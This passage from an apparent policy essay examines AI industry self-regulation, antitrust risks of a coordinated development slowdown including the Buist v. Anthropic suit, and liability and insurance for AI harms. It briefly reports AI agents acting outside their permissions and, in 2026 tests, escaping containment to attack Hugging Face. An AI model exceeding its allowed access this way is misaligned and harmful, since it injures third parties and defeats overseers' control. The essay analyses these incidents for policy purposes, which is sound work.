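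Insurers might fill part of that gap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the leading AI developers, to cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Like the nuclear insurer, it could charge careless members more. Trout thinks this is unlikely unless the government makes developers buy such insurance. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

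AI has even fewer leading firms than nuclear power, which should make peer pressure easier. A few chief executives can each know what the others are doing, and one company may care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than its share. But a self-regulatory body with three or four large members would struggle to expel one of them, and those members might influence it as the Nasdaq dealers influenced the NASD.

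Most nuclear companies had a local monopoly and charged prices that the state regulated, so they weren't really competing, and an engineer who helped another plant didn't harm his own employer. But an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn a rival's secrets. An AI body would therefore need permanent inspectors who don't work for any developer. It would also have to protect its ratings from leaks, because competitors could use a developer's poor score to win customers.

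AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector who returns after two years finds much the same machine. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. An inspector who visited every two years would miss many models, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

There is also no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Economists could show that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution only because the law made every large factory report its emissions in the same way, whether or not it had joined. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If an industry body for AI safety failed as Responsible Care did, outsiders might never find out. The government could prevent this by requiring all frontier developers to publish a few comparable figures, such as how often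 their agents act outside their permissions and how much agent activity they monitor. Without the second figure, a developer that monitored carefully could look worse because it caught more violations.

Self-regulation is harder when it has to include foreign competitors. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators founded an international association in 1989 that also sends teams to inspect its members' plants, including those in Russia and China. So companies from rival countries can sometimes inspect each other. But Chinese and American AI developers, unlike the two countries' power stations, compete directly with each other, and they would have to show inspectors the models they hope will put them ahead.

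## When does cooperation on safety become collusion or exclusion?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so their planned Standards Authority and any promise to slow down together must comply with antitrust law. Such arrangements could hurt customers if products improve more slowly or cost more, and smaller developers if their largest rivals write the rules.

### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

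Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, is the main American law against collusion. It forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate parties, so OpenAI would not break section 1 by delaying a model on its own.

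Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without studying their effects, because such agreements almost always do harm. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category, which lawyers call illegal per se. If three bakeries agree to bake no more than 1,000 loaves a day each, they can't defend the agreement by showing that it improved the bread. The government can prosecute such agreements as crimes.

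Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The defendants show that it also benefits competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could have offered alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

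A restriction that would be illegal by itself may be lawful if it is a necessary part of a useful joint project. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. Suppose several developers build a shared safety test and agree not to train their models on its questions. The agreement restricts how they develop their products, but the test would be worthless without it.

The choice between the two approaches often decides the case. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a plain restriction on output.

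### Two carmakers' cartels and an engineers' code

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had shared their patents on pollution controls and agreed that no company would install a new device before the others. The carmakers had presented this as cooperation on a public problem, but it would also have removed the reward for building a cleaner car first.

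The companies settled later that year through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. They admitted nothing, but promised to license the shared patents free of charge and not to restrain each other's work on pollution controls. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million, about $1 billion, under the EU's equivalent of section 1. Daimler had also taken part, but escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Using more of it removes more pollution, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. For about five years the companies coordinated their tank sizes and assured each other that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology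 to do so. The Commission did accept their joint work on a common filler neck for the tank and on quality standards for the fluid.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a restriction that competing engineers defended as a safety measure. The society's code of ethics forbade members to quote a price until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that people would die in badly designed buildings. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, even for dangerous products, and that anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress. The society could have written a narrower rule, for instance against deceptively low bids.

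A joint standard can therefore be unlawful because it is too low or because it restricts too much. If AI developers agreed that none of them would run more safety tests than California requires, they would be doing what the European carmakers did. Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former second-ranking official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has similarly warned about agreements not to deploy safety measures, according to the French technology site Clubic. If developers agreed to release only one model a year, arguing that rivalry makes them careless, their defence would resemble the engineers'. A joint minimum carries less risk than either agreement because each firm can still compete by exceeding it.

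The engineers' case is a problem for Amodei, who wants developers to coordinate largely because competition pushes them to move too fast. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, offers a way around this problem. According to Clubic, he believes that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the law protects them as ancillary restraints. In the earlier two-firm example, an accident would lead governments to restrict every developer. Preventing it could leave customers with more AI services in the long run, which a court can count as a benefit to competition. But the developers would need evidence that the catastrophe was likely and that a weaker agreement would not prevent it, and a court that treated the agreement as illegal per se would not consider that evidence.

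### From threat data to an agreed slowdown

No court has yet decided how these principles apply to AI safety, so the ratings below are rough.

| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk | What would change the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | A warning that a certain prompt gets past safeguards | Low | Higher if the warning reveals release plans |
| Common tests | One test of how well models carry out cyberattacks | Usually low | Higher if the founders keep rivals from using or improving the test |
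| Joint release conditions | No release until a model passes the test | Moderate to high | Lower if the condition addresses a specific danger and any firm can meet it |
| Agreed slowdown | No new models before June, or a shared cap on computing power | High | Much lower if a law requires or exempts it |

A release condition is easy to mistake for a slowdown because both can delay a model. Suppose developers agree not to release a model that attacks systems outside its assigned target in more than 1% of tests. A firm that solves the problem in March can release in March, so firms still compete to make capable models safe. If the developers instead agree to wait until June, solving the problem by March doesn't let a firm release any sooner.

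Amodei's proposal could include both. Holland & Knight describes checkpoints at which a model with a certain capability would need certain safety certifications. It also describes possible limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, which are closer to the bakers' agreement. Amodei's embedded evaluators are less of a problem, since each company can invite them in without consulting its rivals.

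John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers created a problem for themselves by talking about a slowdown. He told Clubic that they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a by-product. That wording would help them only if it described what they did, because a court can look beyond it to the effect on output.

Evaluators who work for several developers create a subtler risk. To tell one developer that it could slow down without falling behind, as suggested earlier, an evaluator would need information about its rivals' progress. Courts have recently disagreed about whether competitors can collude by giving private information to a shared supplier. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two suits over pricing software that several casino hotels used. In 2025 the federal appeals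 court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas. In July 2026 another federal appeals court revived a similar case about Atlantic City, where the hotels had allegedly supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures. The allegations differed somewhat, but an evaluator with several clients would be wise to keep each client's release plans from the others.

### The request for a waiver

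In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between developers. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

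Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical. Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, collects their replies:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat, in business, is whatever protects a company from new competitors.
- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products, and that AI has no exemption from them.
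- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said that developers do not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

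Zuckerberg takes a view close to Kanter's. He argues that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

These replies are convincing about threat data and common tests. They are less helpful about an agreed slowdown, because Kanter's assurance covers only "legitimate" collaboration and the dispute is over whether a slowdown would count. Amodei asked only for permission to hold conversations, but his plan also needs the developers to reach an agreement.

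Woodward pointed to a statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. The agencies said companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about threats, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it. Such information reveals little about a company's prices, output or plans. The statement is a good model for warnings about jailbreaks or stolen model weights, but it gives no reassurance to companies that want to discuss when to release a model.

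The following year, Congress went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust liability, which shows that a narrow exemption is possible. Only Congress can create an exemption that stops private suits. Guidance such as the 2014 statement describes what the agencies intend to do. A customer or a state attorney general can still sue, and the judge may find the guidance persuasive but is not bound by it. The same is true of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

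Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might suit a government-mediated agreement. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to deal with a threat to national defence, and gives companies that act within them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably serve the purpose. The government used this law in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the president would have to see a threat to national defence, and Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

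By October the companies had gone beyond Amodei's narrow waiver and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is less hostile but also doubts that the companies need a waiver for much of what they want to do. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

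The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September but does not seem to have published any by early December. Antitrust experts were still asking for it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One worried that weighing safety against competition would go beyond the agencies' expertise and might conflict with the engineers' case. Another thought the developers had already shown that only regulation in advance would work. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes its experts anonymously and does not say how many held each view.

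### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California on 18 September. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of the companies' chatbots since 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

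The plaintiffs want damages and a court order. Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) explains that the order would forbid joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates, but would let each company take safety measures independently. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

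Antitrust plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. Suppose a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of ten million subscribers. They would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies would owe $360 million. Damages on that scale could make a company's lawyers cautious even if they expected to win.

The complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked emails. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. They say his request for a waiver shows that he knew the plan was legally risky. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

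Conspirators do not usually ask for permission in public. If courts treat such requests as evidence of guilt, companies will have a reason to stop making them. The plaintiffs fairly respond that doing something in public does not make it lawful. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", and the engineers' case supports them on that.

They may find it harder to prove an agreement. A company can praise a rival's essay without committing to slow down, and Lehane's weeks of joint work could have been about testing standards. Anthropic and Google both announced new models within two weeks of the filing, and OpenAI attributed its pause to its own incidents.

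The plaintiffs must also show that they would have had better products without the agreement. Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have existed. Subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT would need to identify a model or improvement that the alleged agreement delayed.

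The known rulings in the case so far are procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 27 October 2026). The judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026).

Developers now face a lawsuit for going too fast as well. In November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The companies could comply with both suits, since the Buist plaintiffs would accept a developer that stopped on its own or was required to by law.

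### A cartel or a moat?

Gomez, the head of Cohere, calls the leading firms' joint rules a cartel. Clubic reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and called their request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

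Members of a cartel restrict their own output, which harms their customers, while companies with a moat keep competitors out, which harms newcomers first. A slowdown that bound only the four largest American developers would probably help Cohere and the Chinese firms, which could use the time to catch up. Those firms have more to fear from standards that apply to them. A cartel that slows its own products also needs a moat to last, because otherwise customers will leave for a faster rival. Ferguson's remark makes most sense as a warning about this combination, in which an exemption lets the leaders slow down while regulation holds back everyone else.

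Amodei and Altman both say they want the government to set the requirements. The rules they point to spare most small firms, through a revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and a computing-power threshold in Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing. This should reassure a start-up that builds a modest model or adapts someone else's. It is less reassuring for a challenger with little revenue that is trying to train a frontier model, because Amodei's proposal would still subject it to testing.

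Antitrust law gives little protection against barriers to competition that legislation creates. The Supreme Court lets competitors lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals, because people have a right to petition the government. If developers persuaded Congress to pass a needlessly expensive rule, a rival such as Cohere could criticise the rule but could not normally sue them for lobbying. Customers and smaller firms would have to argue against the rule before it passed.

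### How a safety rule can raise rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a large developer has revenue of $10 billion, and a small one has revenue of $1 billion and a profit of $100 million. A new rule costs each $150 million a year. The small developer would lose $50 million a year, so it closes. If the large developer picks up $600 million of its sales and keeps 40% of that as profit, it gains $240 million, or $90 million after paying for the rule, even if the rule prevents no accidents.

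The result changes if the cost of complying is proportional to revenue. At 1.5%, the large developer still pays $150 million, but the small one pays only $15 million and stays in business. The rule then benefits the large developer only if it makes people safer. Fixed costs, such as a security team or a full set of expert tests, are therefore the most likely to push small firms out.

Companies have used safety standards to keep rivals out. In 1980 a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked an American fire-safety association to approve its product in a code that many governments adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic tubing lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found against the largest steel-tubing maker, and the Supreme Court upheld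 the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps companies with a stake from biasing the result.

A profit for the large developer doesn't prove that a rule is bad. In the example, the developer would gain the same $90 million if the small firm's model were so dangerous that it had to leave the market. A safety scheme that never excluded anyone would do little. The fumes from plastic tubing might also have been a real hazard, even though the steel makers stood to gain by saying so.

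### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry about common rules. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their best models on their own servers, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw a model. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do any of this for copies people have already downloaded. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models would therefore ban open-weight models, even if it didn't mention them.

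A rule that requires monitoring addresses a real danger, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Suppose a company's hosted model helps an attacker succeed in 2% of tests because safeguards block most requests. An open-weight model also reaches 2%, even after testers remove its safeguards, because its developer removed the dangerous material before training. A rule that sets a limit of 3% would allow both models, while a rule that requires monitoring would allow only the hosted one, though the two are equally useful to that attacker.

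A limit on results is fairer, but it needs good tests. Testers have to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with an open-weight model months after its release, using methods that may not exist yet. Demanding a wider margin of safety would be reasonable for a model that nobody can recall, but it is harder to justify if the model is no more dangerous than models people can already download.

### Telling a safety rule from a barrier to entry

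A safety rule should be worth its cost even if it removes no competitors. This is a better test than motive, since a sincere developer and a cynical one might propose the same rule. To apply it, we can imagine that the government paid every small developer's compliance costs, so that none had to close. If the rule would still prevent enough harm to justify the total expense, it is a safety rule, but if its main remaining effect would be paperwork, it was mostly a barrier to entry.

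Many rules will partly improve safety and partly exclude competitors, so it also helps to ask whether a cheaper or more open version would work as well. Courts ask a similar question in the last step of the rule of reason in antitrust law. Suppose a standards body requires every frontier model to pass a test for help with biological weapons, and any qualified laboratory can run it. The body's founders then limit testing to two evaluators they choose, with a six-month queue. Those evaluators might catch nothing that other laboratories would miss, but the wait could ruin a start-up with a single product.

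If every founder already meets a standard and every challenger fails it, the founders may have written it around their own products. But they may also just be more careful, so the pattern is a reason to examine the evidence for the standard, not proof that the standard is unfair.

How a body makes its rules affects how much people can trust them. Open membership lets smaller and open-weight developers point out a cheaper method before a rule takes effect. But it also let the steel makers pack the fire-safety association's meeting, so it isn't enough by itself. Giving outsiders votes helps. If a board of nine had three seats for the largest developers, two for smaller ones and four for customers and independent scientists, the largest developers could not pass a rule alone. The four outsiders would need to be independent in practice, which is difficult if the same developers pay for the body's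 work.

A body should also publish its reasons for a rule, including the harm it wants to prevent, the evidence and the cheaper options it rejected. A court or a competitor can then check whether the rule matches the danger. Some evidence about weapons would be too dangerous to publish, but a government scientist could review it. A developer whose model fails an evaluation should be able to appeal to an evaluator that none of its competitors chose.

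American law already rewards some of these features. A 2004 statute covers standards bodies whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. If such a body notifies the government of its work, courts judge that work under the rule of reason, and the body normally owes actual rather than triple damages if it loses. The Standards Authority could try to qualify. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be exposed if they used the Authority's meetings to agree on a slowdown.

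## Is a firm still answerable when the whole industry falls short?

A developer that took too little care may still be answerable for serious harm done by its model, even if its rivals were no better and it couldn't slow down alone. Philosophers and judges have long dealt with people who did what everyone around them was doing, and they have mostly refused to excuse them.

### "A rival would have done it anyway"

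In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming only the person at the top may punish someone who knew nothing about it, while blaming the whole organisation lets every individual escape blame. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. A person can be fully responsible for a harm even if others are too.

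Several organizations also contributed to the faulty tests of 2026. Irregular left machines connected to the internet, and four developers failed to notice. On Thompson's approach, neither Irregular's mistake nor the other three developers' failure to check excuses a developer that could easily have checked the connection.

Thompson also considered the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. Someone who steals an unlocked bicycle is still a thief, even if another thief was waiting behind him and the owner would have lost it anyway.

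For AI developers, the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing is often false as well as weak. Nobody else was about to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had contained its agents. The excuse is more plausible when a developer is deciding whether to sell a capability that a rival is about to sell to the same customers.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case, in which George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the work more enthusiastically. If only the consequences matter, George should probably take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do.

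Anthropic argues that it should stay at the frontier because less careful developers would otherwise set the pace. This resembles the argument that George should take the job because he will do less damage than the other chemist. If George takes the job for that reason, he has to do less damage, and can't later excuse working just as enthusiastically by saying the other chemist would have done the same. Similarly, a developer that justifies its place in the race by being more careful than its rivals can't use their carelessness as a reason to match them.

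### When others don't do their part

Perhaps the best defence for developers is an argument Thomas Hobbes made in 1651. He thought that a person who keeps his promises when nobody else does makes himself prey to the others, so he need not act on the rules of peace until he has some security that others will too. His argument resembles the assurance game. However, Hobbes was writing about people in danger of being killed, and a company that loses some customers is not in that position. He also thought that people without this security must still seek peace where they can hope for it, so a developer that relied on his argument would have to work hard for a common rule.

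More recent philosophers have argued over how much a person must do when others do nothing. Suppose two adults pass a pond in which two children are drowning, and one adult walks away. Peter Singer's view implies that the other should save both children if she can. Liam Murphy argued in 2000 that the duty to help others is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. On his view, she might have to save only one child, which many people find hard to accept. But both views still require her to save at least one, even though the other adult left.

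Murphy's limit might excuse a developer from paying for safety research that its rivals should have funded. But the limit applies to the duty to help, and a dangerous model involves the duty not to harm. If five factories are poisoning a river, no factory may continue just because the others do.

"We could not slow down alone" is therefore a reasonable excuse for only some things. It might excuse a developer that declined to pause for a year, if the pause would have ruined the company and achieved little. It would not excuse skipping an inexpensive check, hiding an accident or refusing to compensate the victims.

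### The tugs without radios

The United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit took a similar view in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter.

Tug owners argued that it was not negligent to lack a radio because owners did not generally supply them. Judge Learned Hand disagreed. He accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever careful people in a trade normally do, but held that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available, inexpensive device, and that the court ultimately decides what care requires.

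Checking that a test machine is cut off from the internet looks a lot like carrying a radio, because it costs little and could prevent a great deal of harm. If someone sued over one of the Irregular incidents, a developer could not expect to win just by showing that its competitors had not checked either.

Common practice still counts as evidence, and some courts have given it more weight than Hand did. In a later ruling quoted on vLex, a legal database, the court said that courts override an industry's custom only when new technology has made that custom negligent. A developer could also argue that nobody yet knows which precautions work for AI, whereas people in 1928 already knew what a radio did.

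### Blasting caps and an industry's joint decision

In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (Weinstein, 1972), a federal judge in New York considered whether a whole industry could be liable together. Blasting caps, the small detonators that set off dynamite, had injured children in 18 accidents. The caps had no warning on them. In most cases nobody knew which company had made the cap, so the families sued six manufacturers, which made up almost the entire American industry, and their trade association.

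The association collected accident statistics, and the manufacturers knew of 86 to 137 such accidents a year from 1955 to 1959. According to the families, the companies had jointly decided against putting a warning on each cap and lobbied against a law that would have required one. The companies replied that they had taken all reasonable steps.

Judge Jack Weinstein refused to dismiss the claims, ruling that in some circumstances "an entire industry may be liable for harm caused by its operations". LexPlug's case summary, *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc*, explains that if a few producers jointly control a risk through a trade association, each may have to prove that it did not make the product that caused the injury. The ruling was preliminary, and the families still had to prove their allegations.

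### Charging companies by market share

Eight years later, California's Supreme Court dealt with a much larger industry in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980). Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to between 1.5 and 3 million pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. DES could cause cancer in their daughters, but only after at least 10 or 12 years. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not identify which one had made the DES her mother took.

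The court considered three existing ways around this problem and rejected them all:

- When two hunters fire carelessly and one hits somebody, a court can make each prove that it wasn't him. But Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 companies, and perhaps none of those had made the drug her mother took.
- Companies that carry out a common plan to do wrong can be liable together. But the DES makers had only relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing.
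- The blasting-cap ruling applied to six companies that had handed safety work to their association. LegalFly notes that Sindell did not claim the DES makers had done so.

The court voted four to three to create a fourth way. If a plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays its market share of her damages unless it proves that it could not have made the dose. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women and each lost $1 million. A company with 30% of the market probably injured about 300 of them, so it should pay about $300 million. Paying 30% of every woman's claim comes to the same amount. *Sindell v. Abbott Labs*, a commentary on the case, gives this as the court's reasoning. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that women could now win substantial damages without showing that any of the companies they sued had probably harmed them.

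Market-share liability works less well if some products are safer than others. Suppose five AI developers have equal shares and each causes $100 million of untraceable harm a year. One of them then halves the harm its model does. If it paid for its own harm, it would save $50 million. Under a market-share rule, the total falls from $500 million to $450 million and its fifth falls from $100 million to $90 million, so it saves only $10 million. Its competitors save the other $40 million. Unlike DES makers, who could not have made a safer version of the same formula, AI developers can make safer models, so this rule would encourage free-riding.

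### How a common standard can protect or expose a firm

If developers agree on a good standard, a firm that meets it has evidence that it was careful. If a firm falls short, a victim can point to competitors that met the standard as evidence that the firm was careless. The tug case suggests that meeting a standard will not be enough if the standard is too low.

Working on safety together can also expose a firm to liability for harm that another firm caused. The leading AI developers resemble the six makers of blasting caps more than the 200 makers of DES, because there are few of them and several share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. If they jointly rejected a safeguard that their own incident data supported, a victim who could not tell whose model had caused the harm might sue them all. The developers might also face an antitrust suit. Copying each other's safety frameworks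 would be much less risky, since imitating each other was not enough to make the DES makers jointly liable.

The standards body could also be liable. *Trade Association Tort Liability* explains that early cases usually depended on whether an association could force its members to follow its standards. A New York court cleared a swimming-pool association in 1986 because it had no authority over manufacturers, though Alabama's Supreme Court later took a stricter view of such associations. The planned Standards Authority needs power over its members to be effective, but that power would make it easier to sue.

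### Making each firm pay for its own harm

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they might not need common rules. In the earlier two-firm example, being hasty gained a firm $3 billion whatever its rival did. Suppose haste also adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the firm's own model does $40 billion of harm to outsiders. If the firm has to pay for that harm, haste costs it $4 billion on average, so it does better by being careful, without having to trust its rival, inspect it or make an agreement with it.

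Holding a firm answerable when its whole industry falls short works best under strict liability, which makes the firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a firm pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. The court has to decide which precautions were reasonable, and the firm may be able to hide the ones it skipped. Under strict liability the firm pays for the harm either way, so it has a reason to consider even precautions that no court knows about.

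Mark Zuckerberg thinks companies already have strong enough incentives to make AI safe. In a post on 15 September 2026, he argued that nobody would want an agent that did not follow their instructions, and that companies face liability if their systems cause harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking other developers to do the same. Clubic reports that he drew a comparison with cars, saying that refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe is quite different from giving up on building better ones.

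Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a similar position. According to ETV Bharat, he said that companies should not release products unless they are confident the products are safe, and that market pressure would hold them to account.

The delay of Muse supports Zuckerberg's claim that a firm can act alone, and his argument is convincing for harm to customers. A business that loses data because its AI agent misbehaves will look for a different agent. In a December 2025 paper on AI insurance, Trout also expects competition to produce a lot of safety work on frequent accidents that annoy customers, but he finds the incentives much weaker for rare disasters that harm other people. One of his hypothetical examples was a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents did something similar, though less serious, to Hugging Face,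 which could not have avoided the attack by choosing a different chatbot.

An agent that follows its user's instructions can also be dangerous to other people. A fraudster wants an obedient agent as much as an honest customer does, so customers' preferences will not fix that problem, which leaves liability, Zuckerberg's other incentive.

### Where liability fails

Each of the following would be enough to make haste profitable again in the example above, where it gains a firm $3 billion.

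*The firm can't pay.* If a firm has only $20 billion, that is the most it can lose in a disaster that does $40 billion of harm, so its expected cost of haste falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, which is about the most insurance a single company can buy. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, and that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors who had just seen the disaster. In mid-2025, he put OpenAI's value at $300 billion and Anthropic's at about $60 billion. Clubic reports that both have since prepared to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more. But companies can't pay claims with a valuation, and a catastrophe might destroy much of it just as the victims made their claims.

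*The cause is hard to trace.* If victims can prove which model harmed them in only half of cases, the expected cost also falls to $2 billion. A break-in usually leaves records, but there may be none when interactions among many companies' agents cause harm. Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for that kind of harm under current law.

*The harm appears too late.* At an interest rate of 10%, a cost of $4 billion in 15 years is worth less than $1 billion today. The managers who made the decision will probably have left by then, and the company may no longer exist. If AI killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages.

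A careless firm can also take customers from developers that expect to pay damages. The threat of a lawsuit will not slow down a start-up that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster or wrongly believes that its model is safe.

### What courts and lawmakers have done

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide proceed, and treated the company's app as a product for some of her claims. Makers of defective products can be held liable without proof of negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not issue a final ruling.

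California's AB 316, which took effect the same month, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't give victims a new right to sue.

The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but a separate directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and partly addresses two of the problems above. A judge can presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove, and someone whose injury was slow to appear can have up to 25 years to sue instead of ten. But only individuals can claim, so neither Hugging Face nor the government agency behind the Medicare portal could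 have used the directive.

### Insurance as a regulator

Insurance can make a firm pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens, because an insurer can charge a careless developer more. A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has little reason to insure against one, which is one reason Trout wants insurance to be compulsory. He cites research on environmental damage that found compulsory insurance can reduce harm.

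The danger of insurance is moral hazard, where people take less care once someone else will pay. Insurance helps only if the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard causes. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and funded research into safer products. But others, according to a cybersecurity study Trout cites, hired lawyers who buried damning information. An AI insurer that did this would make developers even more secretive.

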